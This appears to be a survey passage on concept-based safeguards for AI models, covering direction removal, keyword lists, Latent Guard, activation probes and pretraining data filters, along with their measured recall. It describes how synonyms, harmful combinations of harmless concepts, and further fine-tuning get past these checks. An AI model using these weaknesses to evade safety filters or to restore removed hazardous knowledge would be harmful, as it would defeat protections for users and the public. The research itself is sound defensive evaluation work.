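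They measured the effect with perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of a text. A perplexity of 4 means an average probability of one in four per token. A good safeguard raises the perplexity of unsafe answers without changing that of safe answers. The first number in each cell is for safe answers and the second is for unsafe ones. All the models are chat versions.

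| Model and method | None removed | 5 directions | 10 directions | 20 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, whitening | 3.90 / 5.85 | 4.17 / 6.57 | 4.76 / 7.20 | 5.59 / 8.81 |
| Llama 3 8B, ProFS | 3.90 / 5.85 | 3.92 / 5.86 | 3.93 / 5.86 | 3.91 / 5.84 |
| Phi-3 Mini, whitening | 2.27 / 5.16 | 2.47 / 7.47 | 2.61 / 9.72 | 3.82 / 18.77 |
| Phi-3 Mini, ProFS | 2.27 / 5.16 | 3.47 / 16.34 | 5.00 / 32.02 | 12.99 / 123.09 |
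| Gemma 2, whitening | 3.66 / 6.36 | both over 150 | both over 150 | both over 150 |
| Gemma 2, ProFS | 3.66 / 6.36 | 4.64 / 11.01 | 4.35 / 11.81 | 4.78 / 13.30 |

No single number of directions accounts for harmfulness in all three models. In Llama, ProFS had almost no effect, while whitening with 20 directions raised perplexity by 43% on safe answers and 51% on unsafe ones. In Phi-3, the perplexity of unsafe answers kept rising with both methods, but so did that of safe answers. In Gemma, whitening doubled the perplexity of safe answers after two directions and made the model practically unusable after five.

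Removing more directions can reverse the benefit. Without a safeguard, Phi-3 gave the unsafe answer a lower perplexity than the safe one in 4.9% of cases. ProFS reduced this to 0.8% when it removed five directions, but the rate rose to 12.6% when it removed 20. On a second dataset, of whole conversations, the rate was 0% without a safeguard, 2% with five directions removed, 36% with ten and 82% with 15. The whitening method kept it at 0% with up to ten directions. The extra directions that ProFS removed evidently carried much of what the model uses to assign a high probability to safe conversations, and a test on the first dataset alone would have greatly understated the damage.

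The written answers give some support to the view that harmfulness in a model involves many directions. Belo and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 that no longer refuses, and had a larger model count its harmless answers to harmful prompts. It counted 27 without a safeguard, 24 with two directions removed and 169 with 20 removed. But removing 20 also raised the perplexity of safe answers from 5.47 to 13.19, so some of the 169 may have been harmless because they were poor answers.

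A single direction can also cover more than one harm, so the number of directions is not a count of harms. Belo and colleagues labelled the directions in one Gemma model by reading the answers that scored highest on each. One direction corresponded to identity theft at positive values and bomb-making at negative values. Deleting that direction affects both harms, whereas steering along it away from identity theft would push the activations towards bomb-making.

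### Why the counts differ

A rank of 1 in a chat model and 187 in a text encoder are not contradictory, because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Weight vectors of 55 probes | One direction holds 95% of the squared length |
| Park, Jeong and colleagues | Mean differences for 11 categories | At most 11 directions; six categories keep a clear harm signal outside the general one |
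| Orgad and colleagues | Individual model weights | 0.0005% to 0.001% of weights, which is not a number of directions |
| Belo and colleagues | Directions removed from answer vectors | Up to 20, with the best number depending on the model |
| Park, Lee and Shim | Vectors of 209 harmful terms | Effective rank of 187 after subtracting the mean |

Subtracting the mean can produce most of the difference by itself. Suppose 55 vectors of length one each have 96% of their squared length along a shared direction and 4% along a direction of their own, at right angles to all the others. The measure that Shah and colleagues used gives a rank of 1, because the shared direction holds just over 95% of the total squared length. Subtracting the mean removes the shared part and leaves 54 equally strong directions, so the entropy formula that Park, Lee and Shim used gives an effective rank of 54 for the same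 vectors.

A probe's weights and a term's vector also serve different purposes. The weights only have to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and by LEACE's rank bound, deleting one direction is enough to erase a distinction between two classes. The vector for "stabbing" also has to carry the information an image generator needs to draw a stabbing and not a poisoning. If a safeguard deletes only what the two have in common, the generator may still have enough information to draw either one. Removing what is particular to each of 200 terms can take close to 200 directions.

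Experiments support part of this explanation. Shah and colleagues deleted a direction that separates a label well and found that newly trained probes could still read the label. Park, Jeong and colleagues showed that adding the category-specific parts can affect a model's judgement, but they did not delete those parts. The effect of subtracting the mean follows from algebra, but the example doesn't show how much of the gap between 1 and 187 it explains. To find out, researchers could apply both rank measures to probe weights and term vectors from the same model, before and after subtracting the mean.

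Researchers could also use the matched prompts of Park, Jeong and colleagues to test directly how much a short list of concepts affects harms that aren't on it. They could compute the general harm vector from ten categories, delete it or steer along it, and count the harmful answers to prompts in the eleventh. Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that some of the effect would carry over, and the residuals suggest that hate and adult content would be the hardest categories to affect without including them in the list.

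## What does a list miss when it is used to detect harmful content?

A detector doesn't change the model, so researchers can measure what it misses by running it on labelled content and calculating the share of harmful cases it flags. This share is the detector's coverage, which most papers call recall. But recall only measures detection of the harms in the test, and many tests take their harmful cases from the same list or dataset used to build the detector.

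### String lists

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a keyword filter under very favourable conditions. They collected 6,432 risky prompts for image generators in 14 categories, from bloody content to company logos. They found existing keyword lists too narrow for these prompts, so they had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o pick out the risky words in each one and built a new list from the results. For eleven categories, the list contains the most frequent risky words, 20 to 34 per category. Political figures, logos and cartoon characters have no common vocabulary, so for these the list contains every name in the prompts. These 202 politicians, 440 logos and 198 characters make up 840 of the 1,082 entries.

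The filter detected 92.9% of the risky prompts, averaged over the categories. It caught every prompt for logos and cartoon characters, but only 79.4% of those for "other disturbing content" and 69.2% of those for "other illegal content", a mixed category that includes forgery and poaching.

The researchers also compared the list with three learned filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated two pictures per prompt and counted the prompts that still produced at least one risky picture.

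| Filter | What it checks | Prompts that still gave a risky picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% |
| Keyword list | Words in the prompt | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | The prompt's representation | 17.0% |
| Q16 image classifier | The picture's representation | 51.0% |
| NSFW image classifier | The picture's representation | 66.2% |
| All four together | Prompt and picture | 8.9% |

The learned filters have gaps where their training included no relevant examples. The NSFW image classifier cut the share of explicit sexual prompts that gave a risky picture from 97.6% to 17.2%, but for weapons and conflict prompts the share only fell from 84.6% to 81.6%. None of the three filters was designed for copyright, and 62.7% of logo prompts still gave a risky picture with the text classifier.

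The keyword list's lead means little, because its entries come from the same prompts it was tested on. GPT-4o had also rewritten most of those prompts after being told to emphasise the risk category. As a result, "political sensitivity" is one of the 20 most frequent keywords for political metaphors, although hardly anyone would type it when asking for a picture. For bloody content and drug crimes, a single keyword detected about 90% of the prompts.

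The collection also contains no harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. Entries such as "dark", "money", "store", "power" and "Anna" don't lower the score in this test, but they would block many ordinary requests. The list supposedly detects 99.8% of prompts about political figures, but 17.8% of these prompts still produced a risky picture with the filter switched on. These results can't both be correct if the two tests used the same list and the same prompts.

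### Latent Guard: finding an entry inside a prompt

Latent Guard, a detector by Liu and colleagues, is meant to recognise a listed concept even when a prompt expresses it in different words. Comparing the CLIP vector of the whole prompt with that of the concept works badly, because the vector for "a man gets murdered" encodes the man as well as the murder. Latent Guard therefore adds a small trained layer that picks out the part of the prompt relevant to each concept.

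To produce the training data, a language model wrote prompts containing each of 723 harmful concepts, such as "a man gets murdered" for "murder". It then rewrote each prompt to remove the harm and keep everything else, as in "a man gets kissed". Liu and colleagues trained on 578 of the concepts and held back 145 for testing.

The image generator's text encoder, which stays unchanged, turns the prompt and the entry into one vector per token. The added layer combines them by cross-attention. It computes a query vector q from the entry, and a key k and a value v from each token of the prompt. The weight of each token is

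weight = softmax(q · k/√d)

where d is the length of the vectors (128 in the final version) and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The sum of the values, multiplied by these weights, goes through one more linear step and becomes the prompt's vector for that entry. For the entry "murder", most of the weight should fall on "murdered". For a different entry the same prompt gets a different vector.

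Training moves each harmful prompt's vector towards the vector of its own concept. It also moves away the harmless rewrite of that prompt and all the other prompts in the same batch. The harmless prompts turned out to be essential. Without them, the AUC for synonyms of trained concepts fell from 0.914 to 0.607. (AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

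To check a prompt, Latent Guard computes a separate vector for the prompt with each entry on the current list, and blocks the prompt if any of these vectors is close enough to the embedding of its entry. To add a concept, developers only have to embed it. With 578 entries, the check takes about a millisecond.

The table gives accuracy on sets with equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts, so guessing would get 50%. For the synonym tests, a language model replaced the concept in each harmful prompt with a synonym.

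| Detector | Trained concepts, exact word | Trained concepts, synonym | Held-back concepts, exact word | Held-back concepts, synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 89.5% | 48.2% |
| Similarity of CLIP vectors | 62.8% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 57.2% |
| Language model without a list | 74.7% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 75.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 82.4% |

For the held-back concepts, the string list's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 48.2% when synonyms replaced the exact words. The harmless prompts were the same in both tests, so the whole fall comes from harmful prompts that the list missed. Its recall must have dropped by about 83 percentage points, to 17% or less. In one missed prompt, a police officer "gun downs" pepper balls to disperse a crowd, but the list entry is "shoot". Latent Guard's recall fell by only about 9 points when the same synonyms were used.

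### New to the detector or missing from the list

Latent Guard's layer was not trained on the 145 held-back concepts, but Liu and colleagues added them to the list before testing. The 86.7% therefore measures how well a new entry works without retraining. This is useful because developers who notice a gap in the list can close it in minutes, but the figure doesn't measure how many harmful prompts get through when no entry names the harm.

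Liu and colleagues came closer to testing this when they deleted random parts of the list. They used two outside collections, Unsafe Diffusion and a mix of I2P prompts and harmless captions. They also trained an ordinary classifier on the same data to label prompts as safe or unsafe without a list.

| Detector | Accuracy, Unsafe Diffusion | Accuracy, I2P with captions |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, full list of 578 | 79.4% | 70.1% |
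| Latent Guard, 50% of the list | 60.0% | 62.9% |
| Latent Guard, 25% of the list | 56.0% | 59.6% |
| Latent Guard, 10% of the list | 54.8% | 56.1% |
| Classifier without a list | 73.7% | 65.4% |

With the full list, Latent Guard beats the classifier by about five points on each collection. With half the list, it does worse than the classifier, and the gap on Unsafe Diffusion is 14 points. Matching against entries seems to help when the list is nearly complete and hurt when it has large gaps, because Latent Guard flags a prompt only if it matches a particular entry, while a classifier can flag a prompt that resembles harmful content in general.

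The size of the fall is less certain. Latent Guard had seen the deleted concepts in training, so it may have caught them through related entries more often than it would catch a truly new harm. On the other hand, a prompt's best match usually gets worse as the list gets shorter, so a threshold chosen for 578 entries would be too strict for 58. If the researchers kept the same threshold, choosing a new one might recover some of the loss. The accuracies with the full list are probably higher than developers would get in practice, because the researchers tuned every method's threshold on each outside collection, and developers can't do that for traffic they haven't labelled.

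### Probes trained on examples

A probe needs no list of words, because developers train it on harmful and harmless prompts. The concept list is then the set of harmful examples. The probes that Shah and colleagues trained lost accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, and Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found much larger falls. (This is a different group from the one that built AdaVD.)

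They trained each probe on one set of harmless instructions, Alpaca, and one harmful set, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Its input is the model's last-layer activation at the prompt's last token. The table gives the range over seven models and both harmful training sets.

| Test prompts | Accuracy | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unused prompts from the training sets | 98.8–100% | – |
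| Dolly (all harmless) | 79.2–95.2% | 4–21 |
| HarmBench (all harmful) | 0–30.5% | 69–99 |
| AdvBench (all harmful) | 0.4–43.4% | 56–99 |

Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 points overall, although several of the falls on Dolly were smaller than 15 points. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy on it is the same as recall, and one probe, in a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, missed every prompt.

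A recall of zero is far worse than guessing, so the probes must have learned some feature that leads them to classify these harmful prompts as harmless. Sentence form is a likely candidate, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench and Alpaca consist mostly of commands.

Several experiments suggest that the probes rely on phrasing common to the harmful prompts they were trained on. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the harmful prompts but keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts without changing their meaning, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

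Separate evidence suggests that the probes respond to trigger words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary in the XSTest collection, such as "How to kill a Python process". A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases was also more than 95% accurate on most of the original pairs of datasets. This is weaker evidence, because word counts are enough to separate these datasets, but the probes may not use them.

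The models had information that the probes failed to use. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly. The probes' failure therefore comes from what they learned from two datasets, and more varied training data might fix some of it.

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, trained on much more varied data. For nine chat models, they trained a probe on six of seven safety benchmarks and tested it on the seventh. In each layer, the probe measures how far a prompt lies towards the harmful side by its distance from the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one, by its nearest neighbours, and by a trained linear boundary. It condenses the results from all layers into 39 numbers and uses those to classify the prompt.

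The probe's average AUC was 0.955 when it had trained on all seven benchmarks and 0.898 when it was tested on one left out of training. This drop is much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found, partly because the training data was more varied and partly because AUC depends only on how prompts rank against each other. If every prompt in a new dataset scores lower by the same large amount, AUC stays the same, but a fixed threshold can miss all the harmful prompts.

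Geometry-Lite's recall was low on unfamiliar data. On the three hardest benchmarks, each left out of training in turn, it caught only 29.1% of harmful prompts with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. When all seven benchmarks were used in both training and testing, it caught 75.0% at the same false-alarm rate, though that average includes easier benchmarks.

A simpler version of the probe, which uses only a prompt's distances from the average harmful and average harmless prompts, did better on the three hard benchmarks. It detected 37.5% of the harmful prompts there, although its AUC on familiar data was lower (0.883 against 0.955). Sim and Park found that the trained linear boundary separated the two classes very well on the training benchmarks but kept only 31% of that separation on the hard ones, while the distances kept about 95% of theirs.

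### Asking the model to classify first

A probe can also make more use of what the model already represents. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) adds a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of this instruction. The software then discards the instruction, so the model's answer to the user doesn't change.

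David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, tested this on datasets they had left out of the probe's training. The instruction improved AUC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain was 3.8 points in Llama 3.1, 3.2 in Gemma 4 and 0.6 in Qwen3.5, where the probe's AUC was already close to the maximum. On HarmBench, AUC in Llama rose from 81 to 91 (out of 100).

The names of the classes made little difference to the ranking. When the instruction asked for a classification as "A" or "B", without explaining either letter, the gain was 3.6 points in Llama and 2.7 in Gemma. Naming the real classes did improve recall when false alarms were limited to 1%. An irrelevant fact about the ocean had no benefit in Llama but added 1.3 points in Gemma, so part of Gemma's gain comes from adding any text at all. David and Fomin claim only that their probe's signal carries over better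 to new data, not that it detects harmfulness itself.

None of these experiments measures recall on unlisted harms, because they test on new datasets, which may cover the same harm categories as the old ones. Two benchmarks can both contain requests about weapons but differ in length, tone and sentence form. A probe that fails on the new benchmark may be failing because of the phrasing, as Wang and colleagues found, and one that succeeds may only be detecting familiar harms. To separate the effect of a new harm from that of new phrasing, researchers could remove one category, such as fraud, from all of the training benchmarks and then test on the fraud prompts from those same benchmarks, where the style of wording would be familiar.

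### Harm from harmless parts

Matching entries one at a time also misses harm that comes from a combination of concepts, as with the politician in a prison cell. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "kids", "drink" and "wine", which together can produce a picture of underage drinking.

Detectors such as Latent Guard and the Stable Diffusion safety checker compare content with each entry separately and flag it if any one match is strong enough. Suppose a list has the entries "kids" and "wine", and a detector gives these made-up scores:

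| Prompt | Score for "kids" | Score for "wine" | Highest score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kids drink juice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Adults drink wine | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Kids drink wine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Kids play in a vineyard while adults taste wine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The highest score is 0.9 for all four prompts, so a threshold on it flags all of them or none. Summing the scores separates "kids drink wine" from the first two prompts but not from the vineyard prompt. The scene is harmful because of who is drinking, which is a relation between the concepts. Adding "drink" as a third entry doesn't help much either, since "kids watch their parents drink wine" contains all three.

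Listing groups of three is even less practical than listing pairs, and Nie and colleagues point out that there is no established list of dangerous combinations. The same theme can also appear in many forms, such as "boys drink beer". Their method erases combinations from an image generator. It starts from one example, then has one language model propose others with the same theme and a second model check the proposals. For their tests, they built a set of 10 themes with 100 harmful combinations each.

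Developers can instead list a theme, such as "underage drinking". An encoder may well place "kids drink wine" close to that theme, and Latent Guard's layer could in principle give weight to both "kids" and "wine" when checking a prompt against that entry. Someone must still think of the theme beforehand, as they must when writing a policy for a model to read. Latent Guard's tests don't show how well listing themes would work, because each harmful prompt was written around a concept that is harmful by itself.

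Video generators that accept both a picture and a text create another kind of combination, between the two inputs. *ConceptGuard* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for these generators with a list of 200 concepts, 50 each for sexual content, violence, hate and illegal content. The detector encodes the picture and the text with CLIP, adjusts each one's vector in light of the other through cross-attention, and sets a weight for each. It then scores the combined vector against every concept on the list.

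| Detector | Both harmful | Only the text harmful | Only the picture harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity, text only | 64.6% | 64.6% | 50.0% |
| Latent Guard for text, CLIP similarity for pictures | 99.7% | 99.7% | 77.3% |
| ConceptGuard | 99.4% | 99.1% | 94.4% |

These accuracies are for prompts that use the original wording. A detector that reads only the text does no better than chance when the harm is in the picture. ConceptGuard also has its clearest advantage in this case, where the system that combines Latent Guard with CLIP similarity reaches 77.3% accuracy.

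But every harmful pair in the test has at least one half that is harmful by itself. A system that judged the picture and the text separately could get every case right if both detectors were good enough. The test doesn't include pairs whose halves each look harmless, such as a picture of a glass of wine with the text "the child takes a sip", even though Ma and colleagues say that harm can arise this way.

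ConceptGuard also reached 96.0% on 2,085 pairs made from a different benchmark, without further training. That benchmark has 14 categories of harm and the training data had only four, so some of the harms may have been new to the detector. But the result is an average over all 14 categories, so high recall on familiar categories could hide low recall on a new one.

### From separate recall figures to overall recall

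To find out how much harm a detector catches in practice, developers need its recall on listed harms, its recall on unlisted harms, and the proportion of each in the traffic. If u is the share of harmful prompts that no entry names, then

overall recall = (1 − u) × recall on listed harms + u × recall on unlisted harms

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 10,000 of them harmful, and the harm in 8,000 of those is on the list. The recall figures are invented because none of the tests above provides a reliable figure for unlisted harms.

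| Harmful prompts | Number | Recall | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed harms | 8,000 | 90% | 7,200 | 800 |
| Unlisted harms | 2,000 | 30% | 600 | 1,400 |
| All | 10,000 | 78% | 7,800 | 2,200 |

The detector's measured recall would be 90% on a test that used only listed harms, but it catches 78% of all harmful prompts. If users' interests shift and half of the harmful prompts involve unlisted harms, the same detector's overall recall falls to 60%.

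Suppose the developers add entries for half of the unlisted harms, and the detector reaches 90% recall on those as well. It then flags 600 more harmful prompts, which raises overall recall from 78% to 84%. But if the new entries also raise the share of the 990,000 harmless prompts it flags from 5% to 6%, it flags 9,900 more harmless prompts, or 16.5 for each additional harmful one.

The developers can't find u, the share of harmful prompts that involve unlisted harms, by looking at what the detector flags. Before they add any entries, only 600 of the 7,800 harmful prompts it flags (7.7%) involve unlisted harms. The true share is 20%, but the detector misses most of these prompts. The developers would have to check a random sample of the prompts it lets through. With a 5% false alarm rate, 942,700 prompts pass and 2,200 of them are harmful, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 can expect to find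 two or three harmful ones.

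## What happens when training data are filtered by concept?

Developers can also run a detector on the training data before training a model. If they drop every document or picture that shows a listed concept, the model should never learn the concept, and they have nothing to remove or block later. But a false alarm does more harm here than when screening prompts, because it removes a document for everyone who uses the model instead of affecting one user.

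### The filtered set

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, define filtering formally for image generators. The training set D consists of pairs (x, t), each a picture with its caption. For every concept c, a function L_c(x) is true if the picture shows c. If C′ is the concept list, the pairs to drop are

D_C′ = {(x, t) in D : L_c(x) is true for at least one c in C′}

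and the model trains on D without D_C′.

Computing L_c exactly would require a person to look at every picture, so developers use a detector instead. The set they drop differs from D_C′ because pictures the detector misses stay in the training data and pictures it wrongly flags are removed.

Developers who filter training data by concept have to choose the concepts, define each one carefully and pick a detector. For example, Creţu and colleagues filter the concept "child", defined as any depiction of a person under 18, including drawings and pictures that show only part of the body. Developers of image generators also have to decide which parts of the model to train from scratch. They usually reuse the text encoder from an older model, and the filter doesn't affect what that encoder learned from its own training data.

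### The word list behind C4

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a collection of English web pages from April 2019. Developers have used it to train several language models, including T5, the text encoder on which SAFREE worked poorly. C4's creators dropped every page that contained any word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

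*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without the word-list filter. The filter reduced the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million (7.6%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the remaining pages, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

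The list mostly removed text it was not meant to catch. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mention a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those that mention a race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 removed pages that mention "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual.

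They also estimated the dialect of each page. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The dialect labels are rough because they come from a statistical model trained on tweets, but the gap is large. C4 would contain little African American English even without the list, though. Such pages make up 0.07% of the corpus, and by these figures their share would otherwise be only about 0.11%.

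Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build web corpora. They expect models trained on C4 to perform worse for the groups whose text is missing, but they didn't train a model to test this.

### Deep Ignorance: a term list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a much more specialised list and added a second check. They wanted a language model that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons but was otherwise normal. They tested for dangerous knowledge indirectly with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is fairly harmless in itself but related to such weapons.

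O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers that experts had linked to the hazardous topics, and then check whether each term was relevant on its own. They kept only terms with at least 40% of their uses in these papers rather than in general biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, including ordinary ones such as "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells". Documents with fewer than two listed terms stay in the training data without further checks. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, which estimates the probability that the text is hazardous.

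The pipeline checked all 410 million web documents against the list and ran the classifier only on the 8.4% that the list flagged. The whole pipeline used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. Developers can also skip the classifier and drop every document the list flags, which here would remove about 35 million.

The classifier used a very cautious threshold, rejecting any document with an estimated probability of being hazardous above about 1%. A 50% threshold would have removed only 0.94% of the web documents, so by the classifier's estimate, only about one in nine of the documents flagged by the list were more likely hazardous than not.

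The list's measured recall of 98% is weak evidence of how well it catches hazardous content on ordinary web pages. Most of the hazardous examples in the test are scientific papers, or rewrites of them as articles, lectures and exams. The test also includes 1,027 hazardous web documents, but the researchers drew these from pages the list had already flagged, so it was almost certain to catch them. Adding them raised recall from 98.0% to 98.2%, the increase expected if the list caught them all. Nobody measured how many hazardous web pages contain fewer than two listed terms.

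O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more science and more instructions. In the "completion" version of the test in the table, the model can't compare the four answers, and the software picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25% on both tests of hazardous knowledge.

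| Filter for web text | Filter for final phase | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, completion | General ability, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

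Filtering reduced the completion score to about chance. On multiple choice, the filtered models scored roughly 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. Some of the filtered models' margin above chance may come from skill at taking tests rather than knowledge. On the original version of the benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but weaker clues may remain.

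General ability hardly changed. The apparent gain of about two points in the third row comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it probably isn't a benefit of filtering. But the tests give little information about the harmless subjects closest to the listed concepts. When the researchers measured harmless biology separately, they left out virology because it overlaps too much with the hazardous questions. The filtered model may therefore be worse at harmless virology in ways these averages don't show.

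### How long the ignorance lasts

The filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge after further training on unrelated text, while a safeguard added after training quickly stopped working. The effect of filtering also lasted through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-topic text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards withstood, but acknowledge that it isn't a large amount in absolute terms.

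Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computation to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. Suitable data may be a bigger obstacle, since O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A training filter also cannot stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt or search results.

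Filtering may also work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier models trained without toxic text, which were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model learns a precise fact from a few documents, whereas it can be rude or compliant without any particular knowledge. If they are right, a term list is much better for filtering virology than hate or harassment.

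### Filtering single tokens, and larger models

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) label individual tokens because a hazardous sentence can appear in an otherwise harmless document. They either leave a flagged token in the training text but don't train the model to predict it, or replace it with a neutral placeholder. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

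Filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. At the largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering reduced medical ability to the level an unfiltered model reaches with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering reduced it to the level reached with about 1/30. Rathi and Radford also found that the token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, which counts against the worry that a model must understand a subject to refuse questions about it.

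Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, measured against an unfiltered model of the same size. But a filtered model can still get better with size at the task the filter was meant to impair, as Maiwald and colleagues found with protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as language models learn from words. They trained these models with and without proteins from viruses. Database labels identify the source of each protein, so their filter has few of the errors of a text classifier. One test compared the predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between the two rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. The gap widened, but the filtered model still improved, presumably because some of what it learned from other proteins also applies to viral ones.

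Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every model size, for at most about $80 of computing. A single family of viruses accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's drop in performance at predicting viral sequences, so an average over all viruses overstates the filter's effect on most of them.

### What a detector leaves in the data

Creţu and colleagues tested filtering as a defence against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Removing known abuse images from the training data isn't enough, because a generator can combine concepts it learned from separate pictures. Child safety organisations therefore recommend removing all pictures of children from any dataset that also contains adult sexual content, and several large companies have pledged to follow their recommendations.

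The researchers compared more than 20 ways of detecting children on a set of CC3M pictures of people and a set of LAION-Face pictures with faces. The table gives the most sensitive method for each kind of input. Each cell gives recall, then the share of pictures without children that the method wrongly flagged.

| What the detector uses | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8% / 5.9% | 67.5% / 7.0% |
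| Picture | 87.9% / 10.9% | 86.1% / 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% / 35.0% | 92.4% / 13.3% |

The best method for CC3M combines a list of 556 words that refer to children with a model that processes both the picture and the caption. The list also matches parts of longer words, so "brat" flags every caption containing "celebration". These false matches help explain the 35% false-alarm rate.

If a dataset has N pictures, a share p of them shows the concept and the detector has recall r, the number left after filtering is

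N × p × (1 − r)

If 7% of the pictures in a dataset of 2 billion show children, a detector with 94% recall misses 6% of those 140 million pictures and leaves 8.4 million in the dataset. To leave fewer than 1,000, the detector would need a recall above 99.999%.

The two datasets that Creţu and colleagues filtered are smaller. In CC3M, the filter removed 27.2% of the pictures, including roughly three without children for every one that showed a child. This reduced the share of pictures showing children from about 7% to 0.6%, leaving an estimated 9,800. For LAION-Face, the most sensitive method was too slow and expensive, so they used one with a recall of 87.3%, which left about 519,000 pictures of children.

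Nobody knows how many examples a model needs to learn a concept, but the number can be small. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from occasional phrases in English documents.

Creţu and colleagues measured the filter's protection by training image generators with and without it. To avoid producing illegal material, they used a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses, as a stand-in. They conclude that current filters offer limited protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers and none when the weights are public. The filter also damaged harmless content. For example, generators trained with it were worse at drawing playgrounds and drew mothers differently.

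One proposed standard for concept filtering depends on whether the model's weights are public. If they are, adding the missing concept should take about as much effort as training a new model. If they aren't, a user should need a very large number of attempts to get the unwanted picture. Further training can introduce a missing concept even after perfect filtering, so a better detector alone would not meet the standard for public weights.

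### Concepts learned separately

A generator may still produce a harmful combination, such as "kids" and "wine", after developers remove every training picture that shows both. To prevent the combination, developers have to remove one of the parts everywhere, and their choice determines what else the generator can no longer draw. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove "child" because it is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They also describe an earlier generator that was trained without any pictures of people, and its developers could not get it to draw a person. That filter prevents many harmful combinations, but few users would want a generator that can't draw people.

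### Keeping the unsafe part removable

Deleting a picture from the training data also deletes the harmless information in it. For example, deleting a photograph of a rifle on sand removes information about sand, shadows and metal. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes training an image generator on all the data while keeping restricted concepts in a part of the model that developers can remove afterwards.

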